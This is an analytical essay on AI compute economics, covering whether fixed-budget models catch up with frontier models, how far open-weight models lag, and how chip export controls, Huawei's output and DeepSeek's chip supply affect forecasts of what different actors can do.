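Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that models with small, fixed budgets ("meek" models) will eventually perform almost as well as the best ones, because each extra unit of computation improves a model less than the one before. Even a 6,400-fold lead in computation may therefore be worth very little.

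They measure performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. In an established scaling rule, a model trained with C operations has a loss of

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of computation can lower the 1.7 floor. Two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. Each year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as effective, so both get 3.9 times as much effective computation per dollar. One developer also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year, while the other keeps spending $1,000.

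With these numbers, the gap in loss rises to about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. It shrinks because both developers approach the same floor, though the richer one does so earlier. The date of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.057, from an older scaling rule, the gap keeps growing for about ten years.

Applying the same rule to the two budgets in the table shows that the two arguments are compatible. At the paper's figure of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, the gap in loss is 0.10 in December 2026 and 0.07 in April 2030. The leader's advantage in computation grows 64-fold in that time, but its advantage in predicting text shrinks by more than a quarter. This is consistent with Pilz and colleagues, who expect leaders' advantage to shrink wherever performance has a ceiling or returns diminish quickly.

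The gap closes even faster for someone who only runs models. If running costs fall tenfold, a user with a fixed budget can run a model ten times as large, which by the scaling rule would take about 100 times as much computation to train. The paper assumes that running costs fall ninefold a year, a figure from the Epoch AI study of token prices that Epoch AI no longer trusts for reasoning models. A slower fall would only delay the result. A bigger problem is that someone has to train the larger model and make it available to the user.

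It is also hard to say how much a small gap in loss matters. The paper estimates that an ideal observer who may be wrong 5 per cent of the time can tell which of two models is better after reading about 2.65 tokens divided by the gap. After twenty years the gap is 0.012, so the observer would still need only about 220 tokens, or one long paragraph. Real readers would need far more, but an agent may write millions of tokens on a single job, and small differences could add up.

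Gundlach and colleagues assume that all models learn to imitate the same body of text. They admit that their result may not hold for models that learn from trial and error or from data they generate themselves, and much recent training is of this kind. Their evidence is mixed. On one test of general knowledge, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens moved closer to the best models. But when they compared models of a fixed size, a closer match to a fixed training budget, the gap with the best models seemed to stay constant or grow.

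### Why the answer depends on the measure

A year later, most of the same team made the claim much more conditional. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the follower always catches up in the long run on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure without a limit, it catches up only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which itself grows extremely slowly.

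The table's two developers show where this boundary comes from. After t years, the logarithm of the leader's computation has grown by t × ln 14 and the follower's by t × ln 4, so the difference keeps growing. Taking the logarithm of each again makes the difference constant, at ln(ln 14 / ln 4) = 0.64. Any measure that grows faster than this double logarithm of computation leaves the leader with a lasting advantage.

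The same skill can be measured in both ways. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and one wrong step ruins the task. The model completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n, and the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. The error rates below are invented.

| | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per step, now | 0.1% | 1% | |
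| Success on a ten-step task | 99.0% | 90.4% | 8.6 points |
| Longest task at 50% success | 690 steps | 69 steps | 10 times |
| Errors per step, later | 0.01% | 0.2% | |
| Success on a ten-step task | 99.9% | 98.0% | 1.9 points |
| Longest task at 50% success | 6,900 steps | 350 steps | 20 times |

People who need ten-step tasks done can soon use the cheaper model with little loss, but the leader's advantage grows for those who want to hand over a month's work at a time. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers, one who checks an agent's code every few hours and one who wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible.

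If a restricted country still benefits from better algorithms and hardware, chip export controls only delay it on performance measures that have an upper limit, but can keep it permanently behind on measures that don't. Defenders and critics of the controls could therefore both be right, but about different capabilities.

A capability is useful in absolute terms when its value doesn't depend on what anyone else has. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader is worth almost nothing. A translation or a medical scan is just as useful when someone else has a better model. Long research projects are also useful in absolute terms, even though they have no obvious ceiling. The follower falls further behind the leader but still gets more research done each year than before.

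When only the best performer wins, performance matters only relative to rivals. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of trading, where a tiny advantage in speed can capture the profit, and lawsuits, where one side has to defeat the other. Whether leaders keep their advantage depends more on the purpose than on the field, as chess shows. A cheap smartphone can now beat any human champion, so leaders no longer have an advantage for that purpose. But in a match between two chess programs, the stronger one still tends to win.

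For some dangerous capabilities, most of the harm becomes possible once a model crosses a threshold. After a follower's model crosses it, the leader's further progress doesn't make that model less dangerous, unless the leader uses its own better model for defence. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between the leader's discovery of a capability and its spread to many others the "critical period", when governments and companies can prepare.

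### How far behind open-weight models are

The best evidence on how long followers take to catch up comes from open-weight models. Epoch AI compared them with closed models on its general capabilities index from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

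The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer exercises in simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the longer exercises weaker evidence because there were fewer of them.

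In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) used another general index, from the company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two results from the autumn.

| Measure | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General index, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter test) |
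| General index, yaroslavvb | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Cyber tasks, AISI | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Cyber tasks, AISI | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber index, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities, and the table supports that caution. Lags differ by a factor of two between measures, and they grew slightly on general tests but shrank on AISI's cyber tasks. AISI adds that its finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber skill that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, which is compatible with a lag of a few months if the leading models improved a lot in that time.

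The gap between open models and the leading ones is probably larger than the general indexes suggest. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for public tests. It also notes that leading companies don't always release their best models.

The gap is also longer when measured as the time open models would need to catch up to the frontier's existing score. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 of April 2026 scored 5.8 points more than Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B of nine months earlier. At that pace, open models would need about a year to gain the 8 points that separated them from the frontier. The estimate is rough because each score has an error range of several points. It also depends on the starting date, since the Alibaba model was less than 2 points behind xAI's closed Grok 4 when it came out.

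Measured lags are shorter than differences in spending would suggest. If the leader's effective computation grows 14-fold a year, as in the last column of the first table, a lag of four to six months means the leader has only two to four times as much. Yet Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Some of that money went on running models for customers. Distillation and published research probably explain part of the remaining discrepancy, and tuning for public tests may make the lag look shorter than it is.

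These lags don't show whether cheap models will catch up, because the developers of open-weight models do not have fixed budgets and so are not "meek" in the argument's sense. Fogelson and colleagues report that an index built from many tests rises roughly with the logarithm of computation. If that holds for Epoch AI's index, a steady gap of 7 or 8 points means that open developers' effective computation has remained a roughly constant fraction of the leaders'. The steady gap doesn't show what would happen to a developer that stopped increasing its budget.

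### Small groups

For a small group, the release of a model's weights matters far more than the falling cost of training. By the earlier calculation, a group that could spend $10,000 on training would have to wait 8.3 years to match a model that costs $1 billion today. If a company publishes the weights of a comparable model, the group can have it within months without paying the development cost. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

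Once a model's weights are published, a small group is limited by the cost per task and by which models companies choose to publish. Small groups usually need few tasks, so the cost per task is rarely a serious obstacle, and the view that it determines who can field advanced AI is nearly right for them. Before the weights are published, a developer can restrict access so that small groups can't get the capability at any price they could pay. Falling training costs help these groups indirectly, because more developers can then afford to train a strong model, and any one of them may decide to publish it.

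Small groups also gain most from capabilities that are useful regardless of what competitors have. An academic laboratory can do research that it couldn't do last year, even if a large company does more. The same is true of misuse that requires only a certain level of capability, so the length of the lag between leaders and followers matters a great deal to defenders.

### Firms

A firm choosing a model has to consider whether its competitors may be paying less, as well as whether it can afford the model. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures reflect the developers' advertised prices, not the cost of the computation.

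The cost of checking results narrows the difference. If each result costs $5 to check, as in the worked example, a completed task costs $20.17 with Opus 4.6 and $11.12 with GLM-5.2. Even if Opus 4.6 always succeeded, GLM-5.2 would still be cheaper as long as it succeeded in more than 55 per cent of attempts. A firm that pays for the frontier model on routine work therefore risks losing customers to a competitor that doesn't.

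In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the chief executive of the software company Kong said that use of open-weight models had surged because the flagships were "too expensive". Mozilla's chief technology officer said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost as little as one-fiftieth as much. He is not neutral, since Mozilla has long promoted open software. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

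Cheap models may not raise the profits of the firms that use them. If every translation agency can run the same open model, competition will force them to pass most of the saving on to customers. A firm keeps an advantage only if it has something its rivals lack, such as its own data, or if its customers pay for work that only the newest model can do.

Companies that develop frontier models, by contrast, keep their lead on tasks with a ceiling only until a cheaper model is good enough, so they have to keep finding tasks where better performance still earns more. If they can't, their revenue will not cover budgets that grow 3.5-fold a year, and followers will catch up faster than in the example.

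### States

A state can pay well above the market price, so its main difficulties are the number of tasks it wants done and the risk that another country will cut off its supply.

Falling costs increase the absolute number of tasks an actor can complete. In the first section, an actor with 30,000 old chips could complete about 230 million tasks a year, however much it was willing to pay. If better software cuts the computation per task to a third each year, the same chips will complete 690 million tasks annually after one year and about 2 billion after two. A state with those chips could therefore reach a billion tasks a year within two years without buying more, if it had enough people or programs to check the results.

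The same progress gives a country no advantage over a rival, because the rival's chips also do three times as much. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. But Nvidia produces about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei, so even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run many more copies. That would matter in any contest decided by how much work each side can do. Pilz and colleagues expect this kind of advantage to help large investors with defence even after their models stop being better.

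Open weights protect a state against losing the models it already has, but the state still depends on foreign companies to publish new ones. It could reduce that dependence by training its own. With the fourfold yearly gain in the example, a state that spent $100 million on a training run would match today's billion-dollar frontier model in about August 2028, if it could get the chips and the current methods. That model might serve its schools and tax offices well for years, but it would be much less useful for protecting the country's networks against attackers with the best models of 2028.

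## How the two kinds of analysis compare as forecasts

A government preparing for attackers with the best models of 2028 needs to forecast who will have those models. It can start from costs and work out when a capability will fit an actor's budget, or start from hardware and work out how many chips the actor will have. Analysts have made public predictions with both methods, and some are now old enough to check.

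### What outsiders can measure

AI chips are expensive and few firms make them, so their sales leave records. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by splitting the company's reported revenue among its chip models and dividing each share by the model's estimated price. The errors are usually small. In April 2026, for example, Epoch AI found that it had overstated the world total by about 1 million H100s' worth of computing power, or around 5 per cent.

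China's total is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. China had acquired roughly 1.2 million more legally or from its own factories, for a total of between 1.5 and 2.8 million. Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

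ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares a count of chips with an estimate of the computing that Chinese AI work requires. The count, which includes access to Western cloud services, gives 2.7 million H100s, and the workload estimate gives 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the second author, who made the workload estimate, admits to a lot of guesswork and had already seen the first figure.

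Forecasts of production can be less accurate. A Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Huawei's reported target was 400,000, and Epoch AI now estimates that it made 800,000. The official may have been estimating what Chinese factories could make, but Huawei also had a large stock of foreign parts.

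A site's power supply can limit how many chips it runs. Tech Buzz China estimates that 16,000 Huawei chips would draw about 23 megawatts, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000. But Huawei's older 910C uses about three times as much energy per token as the 950DT, so the amount of work a site can do with the same power varies greatly with the chip.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show how well the owners use their chips. In 2025, media reports suggested that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips were idle. Output also depends on software. In one test, a GB300 system generated 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

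Cost per completed task is closer to what an actor can do. Customers can measure their own by buying some tasks, but measuring someone else's is much harder. OKDiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* describes a leaked transcript, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, in which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that the company sets prices to recover the cost of its equipment in about ten months. If the equipment lasts four years, those prices would recover its cost nearly five times. That is close to Deutsche Bank's estimate of an 80 per cent margin, which makes the price five times the cost.

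A low price can be just as misleading. DeepSeek charged 4 per cent as much for its R1 model as OpenAI did for o1, but RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out that thin profit margins may explain part of the difference. Outsiders also rarely know what subsidies a company receives or how often its model fails on the tasks they care about.

| Estimate | Main source of error | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
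| World total of AI chips | Errors in the accounts | 5 per cent in one known case |
| China's computing power | Smuggling | Nearly twofold |
| Huawei's output in 2025 | Hidden stocks of foreign parts | Two- to fourfold |
| Work done per chip | Software | Fivefold in one test |
| Cost inferred from price | Unknown profit margin | Up to fivefold |
| Cost of a science benchmark in two years | Choice of performance level | A fall of 3-fold or 960-fold |

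The last row extends the yearly declines that Gundlach and colleagues found, which were 1.7-fold at the lowest level of performance and 31-fold at the highest. A cost forecast therefore depends heavily on which task the forecaster chooses.

The two analyses also tend to err in opposite directions. People who count chips tend to overestimate the leader's capability advantage, because followers can copy methods and distill models. For developers of open-weight models, differences in spending seemed to overstate the capability gap severalfold. People who work from costs tend to overestimate how much a follower can do, because they assume it can buy all the chips it can afford. When chips are scarce, that error can exceed a factor of ten.

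### RAND's judgement of Huawei

In February 2025, RAND's Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim wrote that Huawei's AI chips were "currently uncompetitive" and that Huawei was falling further behind because of controls on chipmaking equipment. Their evidence was that Huawei's 2022 chip, the Ascend 910B, was only 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor, while the leading designers were tripling performance with each generation.

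Whether Huawei fell further behind depends on the measure. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the peak arithmetic speed of the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. But Huawei's lag in years is fairly steady, at three to four. Huawei has gained ground in number of chips, from 18 per cent of Nvidia's total in 2025 to an estimated 25 per cent in 2026.

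RAND's judgement that Huawei's chips were "uncompetitive" was already doubtful for running models. The 910C, the successor to the chip RAND discussed, reached 60 per cent of an H100's speed in DeepSeek's tests (Tom's Hardware, *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% Nvidia H100 inference performance*). By December 2026, DeepSeek was apparently earning a good margin running models on Huawei's 950DT. RAND's judgement has held up better for training, since DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Huawei's chips.

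So the judgement was mostly right about hardware but too broad about competitiveness. This only partly supports cost-based analysis, because export controls helped make Huawei competitive by keeping Nvidia's chips scarce in China. Much of Huawei's 2025 output also contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so it was poor evidence of what Chinese factories could do. Lin and Heim had correctly warned that China had probably stockpiled enough high-bandwidth memory to keep making chips "for a while", and the stockpile lasted into 2026.

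RAND's researchers also argued that export controls take time to work, because DeepSeek had bought 10,000 A100s before the restrictions and trained V3 on chips that an early loophole allowed. This implies that later Chinese models should fall further behind. The measured lag of open-weight models grew only from three months to four by May 2026. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that in July Liang put China six to 18 months behind the United States, mainly for lack of computing power. The widening that RAND's argument implies is hard to see so far, but smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation could have hidden it.

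### One Blackwell for four Ascends

In the leaked talk, Liang also said that four of Huawei's 950-series chips match one Nvidia GB300. He didn't say which task he meant, and the 950DT was not yet on sale. In August, Tech Buzz China tested this ratio by modeling the two systems, and in December DeepSeek published its measurements.

| Basis of comparison | Ascends per Blackwell |
|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 5.9 |
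| Memory bandwidth | 2 |
| Liang's rule, May 2026 | 4 |
| Tech Buzz China's model of inference, August 2026 | 2.9–3.3 |
| DeepSeek's revenue per card, December 2026 | 2.7 |
| Writing text at equal response speed, December 2026 | 3.3 |

Liang's rule overstated Huawei's disadvantage by about half, judging by revenue, though by less when both chips had to respond equally fast. Tech Buzz China's hardware-based calculation came closer. Its exact error is uncertain because it modelled the GB300, and DeepSeek may have used an earlier Blackwell chip.

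This test can't show whether costs or chip counts give better forecasts, because everyone was estimating work per chip. It does show that peak arithmetic speed, the usual basis for converting chip counts into H100 equivalents, is a poor guide to how much work a chip does when running models. The choice of measure also affects national totals. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2026, Nvidia's output would be about 200 times Huawei's in arithmetic but only 71 times in memory bandwidth.

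For training, Liang's rule probably errs the other way. Tech Buzz China estimates that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends in a large training run. No one has published measurements that test this.

### Claims that controls had failed

The AI Frontiers review of July 2025 makes the most useful predictions of this kind, because it assesses chipmaking, models and infrastructure separately. It found that controls had badly slowed Chinese chipmaking. Without them, the manufacturer SMIC would have bought its first extreme-ultraviolet machine in 2019 and might have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. Controls had also kept Chinese firms from building data centres abroad. The only announced foreign deal for Ascend chips was for 3,000 in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted it.

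The review concluded that controls had "not really" held back Chinese models, and that was a fair description for the next year. But Chinese developers made these good models while they still had access to many foreign chips. China legally imported about 1 million Nvidia chips made for its market in 2024, and a shell company had illegally obtained over 2 million chips from TSMC for Huawei. Both analyses would have predicted good models under those conditions, so the models' quality doesn't show that chips hardly matter.

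The review's forecast about deployment is a better test. It suggested that Chinese firms might keep developing leading models but struggle to serve enough users. In April 2026, DeepSeek warned that its V4 model would have capacity problems until the second half of the year, when Huawei's new chips were due, the South China Morning Post reported. If cost had been DeepSeek's only problem, it could have raised its prices and bought more chips. It had to wait for Huawei's chips instead, and this favours the analysis based on supply.

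Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argued in February that controls had limited effect and made less sense because AI progress seemed to have "hit a wall". It also expected Washington to keep loosening them. Models continued to improve, and in November Washington also restricted rented chips. These mistakes remove much of the article's argument, though they don't prove that the controls work. The article's best evidence is GLM-5, a Chinese coding model that it says relies entirely on domestic chips.

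In March, Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute made a more testable claim in The Washington Times (2026). He called the denial of chips a "speed bump" and said that China was limited mainly by electricity, data centres, cooling, networks and organisation. He was right that Beijing didn't much want Nvidia's H200. But by May, demand for Huawei's 950PR exceeded planned output and its price had risen by about 20 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Chips were therefore still a serious constraint in 2026, at least for large buyers. Hsu himself said deployment depended on having weaker chips "in large quantities", a condition China could not yet meet. His claim about the long run remains open.

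In April, Chatham House predicted that controls alone would "largely fail" to slow Chinese AI. That prediction is harder to score because it has no date or measure. But Chatham House also recommended adding controls on cloud access, which the American government later did.

Predictions from chip counts have also needed correction. In 2025, Epoch AI judged the domestic supply insufficient for training at the largest scale, though it allowed that such training was possible. In June 2026, the Chinese delivery company Meituan said that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China checked whether this was plausible. The model uses about 48 billion parameters for each token and learned from 35 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter and token, training took

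6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

Training LongCat on 50,000 chips like Huawei's 910B would take about 33 days, so Meituan's claim is technically feasible. This supports the cost view that weaker chips can train large models. But LongCat performs worse than frontier models, and Meituan hasn't disclosed how long the run took or how efficiently it used the chips.

### When budget and supply give different forecasts

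The two analyses can differ widely for a single actor, as they do for DeepSeek. Liang estimated that training a model with 800 billion active parameters, the size he attributed to the largest current models, would take about 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s, not counting research. He said it wouldn't matter if Huawei's system cost 50, 100 or even 200 per cent more, according to GameStar's *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«*. But Huawei had allocated DeepSeek only about 16,000 chips, and Huawei's production was the bottleneck.

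At Epoch AI's assumed prices, the GB300s would cost $2 billion and the Ascends $4 billion. Liang was willing to pay a 100 per cent surcharge, so an analyst working from cost would predict that DeepSeek could train the model once it had raised the money. An analyst working from supply would notice that DeepSeek had 8 per cent of the chips it needed. If training took three months on 200,000 chips, it would take more than three years on 16,000. If Tech Buzz China is right about training, the project would need 400,000 to 500,000 Ascends, more than the total number of 950DTs that Huawei was expected to make in 2026.

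A combined forecast takes the lower of the two limits. If an actor has a budget B, each chip costs K, and suppliers can and will deliver S chips, then

chips obtained = min(B/K, S).

The same rule works for completed tasks. If c is the cost per task and each chip can complete n tasks in the period, then

tasks completed = min(B/c, S × n).

Suppose that DeepSeek had $3 billion for chips, an invented figure. Its reported order of 160,000 more Ascends would change which limit applies.

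| Situation | Budget allows | Supply allows | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026, $20,000 per chip | 150,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| After full delivery, $20,000 per chip | 150,000 | 176,000 | 150,000 |
| After full delivery, $37,300 per chip | 80,000 | 176,000 | 80,000 |

In the first row, neither a bigger budget nor a lower price would change the forecast, and a forecast based on cost alone would be more than nine times too high. After delivery, only the budget limits the number of chips, and the higher price nearly halves that number. Kumar's argument that China can simply pay more would be wrong in the first row and, if China did pay more, right in the others.

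An outsider can sometimes tell which limit applies by looking for unspent money or idle chips. According to Xataka's *Cuatro chips de Huawei por uno de Nvidia*, Liang said that DeepSeek buys as many cards as it can at a reasonable price, because turning money into Nvidia cards is better than leaving it in the bank. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, also write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". Some doubt remains, because more cards may have been available at prices Liang thought too high. The idle chips reported in 2025 suggest that chip supply was not the limit for China as a whole, but many were in badly run centres, where DeepSeek could not easily use them.

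Small groups rarely reach the supply limit. In the worked example, one new chip completes about 30,000 tasks a year, so a group that wants 10,000 tasks needs only one chip. Those tasks would cost about $104,000 at $10.35 each. If the group had $50,000, it could complete only about 4,800 tasks, however many chips its country had.

China's large cloud companies are a harder case. According to UDN, JPMorgan expects domestic chips to meet about 80 per cent of China's demand for AI infrastructure in 2028, up from about 40 per cent in 2025. But the domestic share could double with no increase in the number of Chinese chips if companies halved their total purchases because they could no longer get foreign ones. A useful forecast would also have to give the number of chips, to show whether supply would still be a problem.

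When combining the two limits, S has to be the number of chips the actor can get at the price used for K, because scarcity raises K. Pairing a low official price with the number of chips available on the black market would make the forecast too optimistic.

Uncertainty also matters, because either limit can hold an actor back. Suppose the budget will allow either 50,000 or 150,000 chips, with equal probability, and supply will independently allow 50,000 or 150,000 with the same odds. Each limit averages 100,000 chips. But the actor gets 150,000 only if both limits are high, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise gets 50,000. The average outcome is therefore 75,000, a quarter less than the 100,000 a forecaster would get by taking the lower of the two averages.
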